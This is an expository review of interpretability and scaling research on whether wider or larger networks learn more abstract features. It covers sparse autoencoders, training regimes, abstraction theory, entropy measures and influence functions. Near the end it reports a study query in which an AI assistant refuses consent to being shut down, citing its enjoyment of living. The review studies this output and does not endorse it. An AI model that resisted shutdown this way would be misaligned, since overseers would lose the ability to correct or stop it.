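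However, a specific feature can be useful enough to outweigh its rarity. Elhage and colleagues mention a floppy-ear detector, which might be among the most valuable features for an image classifier that must distinguish many dog breeds. Suppose that four-legged animals appear in 40% of the classifier's photographs and have an importance of 1, while floppy ears appear in 5% and have an importance of 10. By the formula for ignoring a feature, leaving out four-legged animals adds 0.093 to the loss, and leaving out floppy ears adds 0.160. A layer with room for only one of these features would therefore keep floppy ears, the more specific one.

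In a more extreme case, every training photograph shows a dog. The feature "dog" is always present, so a fixed offset can replace it without using a dimension. Even if the network's layers were very narrow, its features would all describe differences between dogs.

Frequency can also favour surface detail. In English text, commas and the word "the" are far more common than almost any topic, so a narrow language model that kept only its most frequent features might have many features for punctuation and very few for chemistry. A model that keeps the most important features will therefore keep abstract ones only where they are frequent or valuable enough.

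### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model, the experimenter knows what the features are. In a trained language model they have to be found, and superposition makes this difficult because a single unit may respond to several unrelated features. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. They call the entries latents. If x is a list of the model's activations, the autoencoder computes

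f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first step decides how strongly each latent is active, using a function σ that sets most of them to zero. The second adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents and λ sets its strength. Some versions instead fix the number of latents that may be active. Either way, the autoencoder has to describe each input with only a few latents.

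The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and this choice affects how abstract the latents are. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionary still represents punctuation implicitly, because the direction of each specific latent includes the direction for punctuation.

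Feature absorption is a partial form of splitting, in which the general latent remains but stops responding to some of its cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words in general, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. From the larger dictionary alone, the model would seem not to treat "Lily" as a female name.

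The limit on active latents causes this. If "female" and "Lily" have separate latents, the name "Lily" activates both. If the "Lily" latent also includes the direction for "female", the autoencoder can reconstruct the same activations with one latent. A larger dictionary has room for more of these special cases.

### What large dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary describes each input with fewer active latents, but it loses the independent concepts of blue and square.

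To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, while the reconstruction error fell by more than half. They then added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something already there.

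A larger dictionary covers things that a smaller one missed and also divides up what the smaller one already covered. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Many others were finer versions of latents in the smallest dictionary, and some resembled several of those latents at once, as a blue-square latent would resemble those for blue and square.

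Leask and colleagues examined the combined latents with a meta-autoencoder, their term for a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions in an existing dictionary instead of on a model's activations. They rebuilt each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 latents from about four entries in a second dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

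The 2,304 entries explained 55.47% of the variation among the original directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of the entries that made up a latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries were similar to the latents of an ordinary small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, so many narrow latents in the large dictionary seem to be combinations of broader ones. But almost half of the variation remained unexplained, and some of the broader entries concern spelling rather than meaning.

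### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The main part of the loss is

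Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the five sizes.

This penalizes absorption. If a general latent among the first 2,048 stops responding to "Lily" because a later latent responds instead, the smallest dictionary can no longer reconstruct that part of the activations. Training therefore pushes the early latents to cover broad categories completely and leaves the later ones to add detail. In artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary autoencoder's general latents switched off when a specific feature was present, while the nested autoencoder's general latents stayed on.

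The main benchmark for Gemma tested whether the latents represent the first letter of a word. The table compares the nested dictionary with an ordinary one at an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

These scores use all 65,536 latents, so they show that general latents remain in a large nested dictionary. The evidence for the small dictionaries inside it is less direct. In a separate experiment, the early latents were active more often than the later ones, as expected of general features. Meta-autoencoders also explained less of the variation in nested dictionaries than in ordinary ones (42% against 55% at the largest size), which suggests that nested dictionaries have fewer combined latents.

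The benchmark measures whether a broad category stays whole, but a broad category may still be superficial. "Begins with E", for example, covers many words but ignores what they mean. The nested dictionary also did better at isolating properties such as a person's profession or gender, so the improvement extends beyond spelling.

It is less clear whether the nested latents are easier to understand. Bussmann and colleagues found them about as interpretable as those of ordinary dictionaries. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared nested dictionaries with ordinary ones pruned to their most strongly active latents. The nested dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but the pruned ones had more interpretable latents.

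### When splitting reverses

The features in a small dictionary need not be general. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents among features, much as Scherlis and colleagues treat the allocation of dimensions. If each feature is either present or absent, and missing any present feature raises the loss by the same amount, the best dictionary of N latents contains the N most frequent features. Larger dictionaries then add rarer features, whatever their level of abstraction.

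Extra latents may also be wasted. Some features vary continuously, for instance around a circle, and an autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each for a narrower part of it. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features because a single continuous feature took up most of the other latents. They do not know whether this happens in real models.

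In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest evidence against a simple link between dictionary size and specificity. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones.

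Peng and colleagues also tracked a latent for text beginning with the letter "a". The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of inputs that activated the latent.

| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead. The dictionary with 131,072 latents contained both those specific latents and a complete general one.

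Peng and colleagues had changed the number of active latents along with dictionary size, allowing 32 in the two smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. In this case, the splitting came from allowing too few active latents for the size of the dictionary.

Peng and colleagues also found that small dictionaries sometimes contain muddled latents. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which are linked only by a shared word. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these topics, and these narrower latents are closer to what people would call concepts. The study tested only embedding models, so its results may not apply to the internal layers of models that generate text.

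### Why a dictionary is a poor guide to the model's own capacity

Each comparison of dictionary sizes uses the same activations from the same trained model. When "female words" loses "Lily" between one dictionary and the next, the language model still represents the name in the same way. Dictionary size is a property of the tool used to measure the model, so these results don't support the original claim, which is about the size of the network.

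The sparsity penalty is also specific to the autoencoder. Ordinary training does not directly penalize a language model for each active feature, so the model can represent "Lily", "female name" and "character in a story" at the same time. There is an indirect penalty, because features in superposition interfere more when more of them are active. In the toy models, this penalty shrinks as the layer gets wider, so if it encourages combined features at all, it should do so more in narrow networks, which is the opposite of what the original claim predicts.

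Using the same dictionary size for language models of different widths would not settle the question either. A larger model may have more features, in which case a fixed-size dictionary would capture a smaller share of them, and would tend to capture the most frequent ones. The larger model could then look more general only because the dictionary left out its more specific features. Researchers would have to vary the dictionary size and the number of active latents for each model and check that the result holds throughout. They could also avoid dictionaries by choosing general and specific properties in advance, such as whether a text in any language is about food or whether it names one particular dish, and testing how accurately a simple classifier can predict each property from each model's activations.

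## What changes inside a network when it is made wider

Comparing networks of different widths avoids the problem with dictionaries, because the networks themselves differ. But widening a network can change how it trains as well as how much it can represent. Under some common settings, very wide networks train in the lazy regime, where their internal features barely change.

### Why features can freeze in a wide network

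Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and the output

f = (1/Nᵃ) Σ vᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. The exponent a sets how strongly the output shrinks as the network gets wider. Suppose that the activations start at around 1 and that each output weight is either +1 or −1 at random. Most of the terms then cancel, and the sum is typically about √N. Dividing by √N (a = ½) therefore gives an initial output of about 1 at any width, which is the usual choice.

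Training can make the terms add up instead of cancelling by raising the activations with positive output weights and lowering the others. If every activation changes by δ in this way, the output changes by Nδ/√N = √N × δ, so units in a wider network can change less and still produce the same change in output. If the network divides by N instead (a = 1), the output changes by only δ. The table shows how much each activation must change to change the output by 1, with the output weights held fixed.

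| Width | Dividing by √N | Dividing by N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the lazy regime (middle column), the change in the features during training shrinks toward zero as the width grows, although the network can still fit its data. In the feature-learning regime (right-hand column), the features have to change at every width. The output in this regime starts close to zero because the initial sum, which is about √N, is divided by N.

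A lazy network is effectively a fixed set of random features with adjustable weights on top, which limits what it can learn from a reasonable amount of data. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) gives the example of parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. A small network can compute parity, but the number of examples a lazy network needs to learn it grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length.

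Changing the scale of a network's output can put it in either regime without changing its width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier (0.1), the weights of the 200 units grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used, so the network found the structure of the task. With a large multiplier (30), the error fell but the weights hardly moved, and the network did not find that structure.

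### Keeping the features moving

Dividing by N also makes the training signal that reaches each unit N times smaller. A step size that works for 100 units would hardly change the features of a network with 10,000, so the step size has to grow with width. Increasing the step size in this way doesn't work if the network divides by √N instead, because a step that changed every activation by 1 would change the output of a network with 10,000 units by 100, and training would become unstable.

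Maximal-update parametrisation is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights, output scale and step sizes to its width. The rules keep the features in every layer changing by a similar amount per step at any width. Engineers use them because settings tuned on a small network then also suit a large one. For the same reason, they make comparisons between networks of different widths fairer.

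Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is divided by √N. They calculated how far apart the average features of two classes lie, using 1,000 CIFAR10 images of aeroplanes and cars. When N was much greater than the number of training examples, training left this distance unchanged. When the two numbers were comparable, training changed the distance by an amount that depended on how closely the network had to fit the labels. This dependence almost disappeared when the labels were assigned at random.

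The narrower network reorganises its features around the categories, and the wider one does not. This difference looks like good evidence for the original claim only if we ignore the factor of 1/√N, which freezes the wide network's features. We can therefore learn little from this result about what extra width does when the features can change.

There is some dispute about whether lazy features freeze at all. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, agree that the change in each unit vanishes as the width grows, but found in experiments that the total change across the layer does not. Their result fits the arithmetic above. If N units each change by 1/√N, the squared changes add up to 1 at any width. However, the squared activations add up to about N, so relative to the activations, the change still vanishes as the width grows. Both sides can be right,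 since one measures the total change and the other the change in each unit.

Accuracy does not show which regime a network is in. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on CIFAR10 with different output scales. Its accuracy on new images rose during training in both regimes, although the weights barely changed in the lazy one. Comparing only the accuracy of narrow and wide networks could therefore hide a difference in their training regimes.

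### Networks that behave alike across widths

When networks of different widths do learn features, they can be very similar. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compares networks trained on each example only once, so they cannot memorise repeated examples. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of CIFAR10-like images, this lasted throughout training for networks of realistic width. Their internal representations were also consistent across widths.

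These results are evidence against both the original claim and its rival, at least for easy tasks and networks that are already fairly wide. If extra width moved a network towards either lower-level or more general concepts, networks of different widths should disagree about some examples.

On harder tasks, including language modelling and classifying images from the large ImageNet collection, differences between narrow and wide networks grew during training. Part of the difference came from the random starting weights, which caused more variation in narrow networks. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes this variation, but the average was still worse than a single wide network. The paper calls the remaining gap the "bias of narrower width". Narrow networks therefore make systematic errors that wide ones avoid, but the gap in error does not show whether they lack general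 concepts or specific details.

Vaintrob and Hänni give a theoretical reason why infinite width need not change what a network can learn. They study networks of fixed depth whose inputs are strings of d yes-or-no values, with the output divided by N. Instead of following training step by step, they start with random weights and ask how likely such a network is to fit the target function by chance. If π is the probability that a network of width N has an average squared error of at most ε, the complexity of the target is

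s = the limit of −(1/N) log π as N grows.

The quantity s is roughly the negative log probability, per unit, that the network represents the target. For example, if the probability is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for a network of 1,000 units and e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for one of 10,000, then s = 2 in both cases.

An infinitely wide network can learn a family of targets from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when a network whose width is polynomial in d can. The first half of the proof selects a limited number of units from the infinite network and shows that they can closely reproduce its output on every input. The second half replaces each unit of a small network with many slightly different copies. A very wide network may therefore be doing the same thing as a narrower one, with more copies of each unit.

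Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem applies to an idealised learner that averages over all weights in proportion to how well they fit, and they do not claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions. A polynomial difference can also be large in practice. Two networks can also compute the same function with different internal concepts.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compares the hidden representations of image networks of various widths and depths. When a network's capacity was large relative to its training set, a long run of layers had nearly the same representation, which the paper calls a block structure. These layers mostly preserved and passed on the single direction along which their activations varied most. The block was different in each network, but representations outside it were often similar across widths and depths.

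A block of layers dominated by one direction is unexpected under the original claim, which predicts that a network will fill spare capacity with low-level detail. But the block isn't a sign of greater abstraction either, because the direction is specific to each network and need not correspond to any concept. The same study found that wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy made different errors and did better on different classes, so how a network is enlarged also matters.

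### An exact theory of abstraction

The studies above compare whole representations. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, instead follow a single concept through training and calculate how abstract its representation becomes. In their main example, an object is either a square or a circle and either red or blue. They take the average activations for each of the four combinations and find the direction that leads from circles to squares, once among the red objects (u_red) and once among the blue ones (u_blue). The abstraction of shape is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

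α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

α is 1 if the network represents shape the same way for every colour, and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. It corresponds to the second of the three tests of level, whether superficially different cases are represented alike. The network can still represent colour in a separate direction when α is 1.

Suppose that u_red is (2, 1) and u_blue is (2, −1). The first coordinate is the part of shape that is the same in both colours, and the second is the part that depends on the colour. Yang and colleagues treat these as signal and noise. The ratio of their squared sizes is ν = 1/4, and the abstraction is

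α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) = 0.6.

The score α indicates how well a simple classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles would work on blue ones. If the shapes are well separated, its error rate might be 2.3% when α is 1. With the same separation, the error rate would be 11.5% when α is 0.6, and the classifier would do no better than chance when α is 0.

Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly for networks without nonlinear functions. If ν_x is the noise ratio of the raw inputs and ν_y that of the training targets, then a network with L hidden layers ends with a noise ratio of

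ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With one hidden layer, the final value is the geometric mean of the two ratios. With more layers, it moves towards the targets' value. In one example, ν_x is 0.7 and ν_y is 0.1, so the inputs have an abstraction of 0.18 and the targets 0.82. The final abstraction is 0.58 with one hidden layer, 0.74 with four and 0.81 with forty. Depth makes the representation more abstract only because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the inputs were more abstract, extra depth would make the representation less abstract.

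Abstraction may also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. With very small initial weights, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, while with very large ones it never exceeds its final value. Small initial weights put the network in the feature-learning regime and large ones in the lazy regime, so this is another way scaling affects what a network learns. Because abstraction can rise and fall during training, two networks measured after the same number of steps may differ only in how far along the same curve they are.

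To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, varying the size and orientation of the objects and the colours of the floor and walls. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The highest abstraction reached in training fell as they raised the variance of the initial weights from 0.03 to 30. The final abstraction rose as they increased the depth from two to eight blocks of layers, and within the deepest networks it also rose from one block to the next.

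The deeper networks had more parameters and used more computation, so these results are evidence against a general link between greater capacity and lower-level concepts. They do not directly test the effect of width, which was 32 in all of these networks.

### What the theory implies for width

In the exact solution, the final abstraction depends on the inputs, the targets and the depth, but not on the width. Width can still affect the highest abstraction reached, because the relevant measure of initial size is a sum over all the hidden units. Doubling the number of units without shrinking their initial weights doubles that measure, on average. A wider network would then reach a lower peak, as the original claim predicts.

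Reducing the initial variance in proportion to the width can cancel this effect. According to the theory, abstraction could therefore fall or stay level as width increases, depending only on how the experimenter sets the starting weights. A straightforward test would be to train the same convolutional networks at several widths, with and without this correction.

Abstraction scores also depend on whether activations are measured before or after the nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinear function never increase a positive abstraction score and usually lower it. In Gemma 4 E2B, an openly available language model, they replaced the nonlinear function in the last block with a linear one and measured the directions for 18 pairs of languages, such as English to Spanish. The average abstraction score rose from 0.207 to 0.242. If researchers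 measure one network before the nonlinear function and another after it, they could find a difference unrelated to size.

### Entropy per dimension

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) directly measured how representations change with width. They trained transformers with layers of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions to translate sentences into formal expressions. These were logical formulas in one dataset, SLOG, and database queries that answer questions about films in the other, CFQ. They trained each network with ten random seeds and tested it on new sentences designed to be difficult.

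To estimate how compressed the representations were, they looked at one dimension at a time. They divided the range between its lowest and highest activation into N bins of equal width and counted how often the activations fell in each. If p(d,n) is the share of activations in bin n of dimension d, the entropy per dimension is

H = (1/D) Σ_d Σ_n −p(d,n) log p(d,n),

where D is the number of dimensions. They scaled the result to run from 0, when all activations fall in one bin, to 1, when they are spread evenly. With four bins, for instance, shares of 25% each give 2 bits and a score of 1. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 1.36 bits and a score of 0.68.

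The entropy per dimension fell late in training, and fell further in the wider networks. Conklin and Smith note that this seems to conflict with the idea that people generalise well because their limited capacity stops them from memorising everything. On that view, the narrow networks should have compressed the most.

The other measurements support the original claim better. Conklin and Smith calculated how much knowing a word, or its part of speech, reduces the entropy of its representation. They also measured how clearly the representations of different words or parts of speech were separated. The smaller networks scored higher on both measures, but the larger ones were better at separating word pairs, meaning they represented the same word differently depending on the word next to it.

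A part of speech is a general category that covers thousands of words, while a word pair is more specific than a single word, so in this respect the smaller networks had more abstract representations. But they also aligned more closely with individual words, which are hardly abstract, and they did worse on both tasks. A network has to represent words in context to understand a sentence, and a small network that represents "bank" the same way everywhere does not distinguish the word's different meanings.

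Some evidence suggests that this use of context helps. Among ten networks of the middle size trained on CFQ, those that separated word pairs more clearly did better on the difficult sentences, with a correlation of 0.65. However, networks of this size got only 7.6% of those sentences right on average, so even the better ones had not learned the general rules of the language.

Conklin and Smith took most of their training settings from the datasets' creators and the original transformer, and warn that some results may depend on these choices. They also report that networks of different sizes moved from one phase of training to the next at different times. Tuning each width separately would help show how much of the difference comes from width itself.

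### Less per dimension, more in total

Lower entropy per dimension does not mean that the whole representation contains less information, because the total also depends on the number of dimensions and how strongly they depend on each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network of width 64 has 3 bits of entropy per dimension and one of width 256 has 2. If the dimensions were independent, the totals would be 64 × 3 = 192 bits and 256 × 2 = 512 bits, so the wider network would contain more than twice as much information. If instead any one of the 256 dimensions determined all the others, the wider network's total would be only 2 bits.

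Conklin and Smith use the same trade-off to explain why the wider networks compress more. They compare a representation to a message in which each dimension is one symbol. Morse code uses only two symbols, so its messages are longer than ordinary text, but an operator on a noisy line only has to tell a dot from a dash. In the same way, they argue, a wide network has room to spread information over many dimensions and can make each one easier to read.

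Their experiment also does not test the limits of the networks' total capacity. CFQ has 100,000 training sentences. At ten words each, that would be a million representations, which about 20 bits are enough to tell apart. Even with two bins per dimension, a layer of 64 dimensions has 2⁶⁴ possible codes. Every network had enough dimensions to keep every word in every sentence distinct, so the results cannot show what a network does when it has too few.

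Researchers also disagree about whether such estimates measure information at all. A trained network normally gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, the activations in principle identify the input perfectly, no matter how close together they are. Binning treats nearby values as identical, so tight clusters look like lost information. Goldfeld and colleagues, whom Conklin and Smith cite, point out that the method measures clustering more than true entropy. Conklin and Smith accept this but argue that clustering is enough for their purposes.

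Clustering matters for abstraction if later layers cannot use small differences within a cluster. One could check this by adding noise to the activations, as Tsvetkov and colleagues did, and seeing whether the network's answers change. With equal-width bins, one extreme activation can also stretch the range and push nearly all the others into a few bins. If extreme values are more common in wide networks, those networks will look more compressed than they are.

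### The same question in larger language models

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, extended the measurements to language models with a different estimate of entropy. He scaled each representation to length 1 and compared it with 50 random reference points on a sphere, instead of using bins. Each representation counted mostly towards the points nearest to it, and the entropy was high if the totals were spread evenly over the points. Binning tended to underestimate entropy on artificial data whose true entropy was known, especially in high dimensions. If the same bias affected the earlier study, it could explain part of the extra compression in wider networks, although that study measured one dimension at a time, which should have reduced the bias.

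Conklin applied the new estimate to the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The entropy of whole layers rose steadily with model size. The average entropy of groups of 32 dimensions began to fall in the largest models, and was nearly the same in the 12-billion-parameter model as in the smallest. So within the Pythia family, larger models did not always compress each part of a layer more.

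The smallest model has 128 dimensions per layer, or four groups of 32, and the largest has 5,120, or 160 groups. With about the same entropy per group, the largest model could hold up to 40 times as much information in a layer. The actual figure must be lower, because the groups are not independent. Conklin warns that the entropy of whole layers is not comparable between widths, so it does not give the actual figure either. With 50 reference points, it can never exceed log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, however wide the layer is.

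As in the earlier experiments, larger Pythia models used a smaller share of their representations for individual words and a larger share for words in context. Their representations also contained more information that neither individual words nor short word sequences could explain. This information could include abstract properties such as grammar and meaning, but it could equally be noise or quirks of the models.

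Pythia models differ in both width and depth, so Conklin also compared versions of the language model BERT that differed in only one. Increasing either gave more weight to context, but width had the stronger effect. Only width made the representations of two-word and three-word sequences easier to separate. Depth mainly increased the unexplained remainder, which Conklin suggests may reflect more abstract information about grammar and meaning. If he is right, adding layers increases abstraction more than adding width does, which would agree with Yang and colleagues' theory.

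Information about context helps with some tasks but not others. Conklin measured how much information 25 BERT models held about individual words and about context, before the models were trained further on specific tasks. The models differed only in their random starting weights. Those with more information about individual words later did slightly better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. A single word such as "awful" often reveals the tone of a review, so a less contextual representation can work better for this task. Models with more information about context did better at a task that involves comparing the meanings of two sentences.

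Conklin's thesis also contains a result that supports the original claim. In experiments where networks developed their own languages, the networks with fewer hidden dimensions developed more regular languages, which varied less in how they expressed the same thing. Width may affect the networks' internal representations differently from the messages they send, because extra width gives the representations more room without making the messages longer.

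### Dimension and collapse

How much the total information grows with width depends on how many of the extra dimensions the network uses. The intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where the activations lie. Activations that lie on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a layer with a thousand units.

A simpler measure uses only the variances λᵢ of the activations along directions at right angles to each other:

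(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

This measure gives 64 for a layer of 64 dimensions with equal variances, but about 2.6 if one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 63 have a variance of 1. The image networks with a block structure resemble the second case, since a single direction dominated many of their layers. A large network can therefore have a lower-dimensional representation than a small one by this measure.

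A low dimension is not enough to make a representation abstract, however. The other 63 directions still exist and may carry details that the network uses. The dimension also depends on the training regime. Chou and colleagues measured how easily a network's last layer separates classes, using a quantity called manifold capacity. If R is the spread of a typical class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the class varies, then the capacity is approximately

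(1 + 1/R²) / D.

A class with R = 1 and D = 10 has a capacity of 0.2. Reducing R to 0.5 and D to 5 raises the capacity to 1. Chou and colleagues found that capacity rose more during training when the output scale favoured feature learning. Comparing the dimensions of narrow and wide networks is therefore meaningful only if their outputs are scaled comparably.

In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all training examples of a class end up at nearly the same point in the last hidden layer, and the class averages are equally far apart. Ten class averages then span nine dimensions, whether the layer has 20 units or 20,000. If networks of both widths collapse completely, their last layers have the same geometry, and any difference in how they process the images must be in the earlier layers.

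Collapse does not guarantee that the classes are meaningful either, since a network trained on random labels might collapse too. Comparing widths would therefore also require checking where new images fall in each network's representation space.

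## Whether larger language models generalise more abstractly

Most comparisons of language models of different sizes support the claim that larger models generalise more abstractly. In several experiments, larger models depended more on what a text meant and less on its exact words. Showing that size itself is the cause is harder, because larger models are usually also better at predicting text.

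### How influence functions work

Suppose a model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". To find out how much one training passage contributed to that answer, researchers could add a second copy of the passage, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changed. Doing this for millions of passages would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change without retraining.

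Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over N passages. An extra copy of passage z makes it count slightly more in that average, which moves the best weights a little. To estimate the effect on an answer, one first calculates how the loss on the passage changes with each weight, written ∇L(z). This gives the direction in which the passage pushes the weights. One then divides the push by the curvature of the average loss, H, which measures how strongly the rest of the data hold the weights in place. The last step is to multiply the resulting shift by ∇f, the sensitivity of the answer's log-probability f to each weight. The influence of the passage is

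I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

and one extra copy changes the log-probability by about I(z)/N.

In a model with a single weight, increasing the weight might raise the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2 and lower the loss on the passage at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. If the curvature were 40, the influence would be only 0.15, because the other passages would keep the weight almost where it was.

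For a real model, H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to calculate exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it with much smaller matrices for each layer, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. A score of 1 on their scale means that an extra copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

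The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens in large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore modified the formula's curvature term. Their scores estimate how the answer would change if the model fitted the passage slightly better while staying close to its current weights and outputs. The researchers expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as grokking.

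### Matching words and matching themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four models from the AI company Anthropic, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They searched at least 10 million training passages for those that most influenced each query, meaning a prompt and its answer.

In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, each of the 20 most influential passages shared a short string of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was a report on Israeli politics that contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the two most influential passages shared little wording with the query. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to abandon a computer that seems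 lonely, and the second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

The table gives Grosse and colleagues' examples for five other queries, with the influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI should trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | A discussion of how to design goals for AI agents (0.126) |
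| A sum about someone selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in a lift accident (0.411) | A calculation of the average number of friends (0.081) |
| Completing a search program with obscured variable names | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A similar search program in another programming language (0.015) |
| A joke answer about Canada's prime minister that mentions the band Nickelback | A post about Nickelback (2.570) | A satire on Brexit (0.096) |
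| What people use to measure inflation | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index (0.055) |

Some of the examples for the largest model were not its top-ranked passages. The example about friends ranked second, after a trigonometry problem, and the search program ranked third.

The inflation query showed no such difference between small and large models, because a model of any size can learn a simple fact from passages that state it. For famous quotations, the most influential passages contained nearly the same text in all the models. The difference appeared when the query involved reasoning, or a theme that can be worded in many ways.

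The scores also fell as model size increased. A score of 2.570 means that one extra copy of the passage would make the answer about 13 times as likely, while a score of 0.096 means it would make the answer about 10% more likely. The larger model seems to depend less on any single passage, which would be expected if it combines information from many texts. But it may also have already given the answer a higher probability, leaving less room for it to rise.

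Grosse and colleagues judged the themes by reading the passages, and excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but it is unclear whether they were errors of the method or real influences. If they were real, excluding them would hide some of the word matching, perhaps including some in the largest model.

### Translated queries and reversed sentences

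Grosse and colleagues tested four language models of different sizes. For two queries, one about shutdown and one about water, they found the ten English passages that most influenced each model's answer. They translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translated answers. The influence nearly disappeared in the smallest model, which had 810 million parameters, and grew gradually with model size.

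This supports the rival claim, since a passage can only influence an answer in another language if the model represents something that the languages share. However, the test depends on the earlier result, because each model had its own ten passages. If the smallest model's passages matched the English query mainly in wording, they would have had little influence on its answer to a query in Korean. Giving all four models the same passages, chosen for their meaning, would be a cleaner test. The smallest model may also have been too weak in Korean or Turkish to use any passage.

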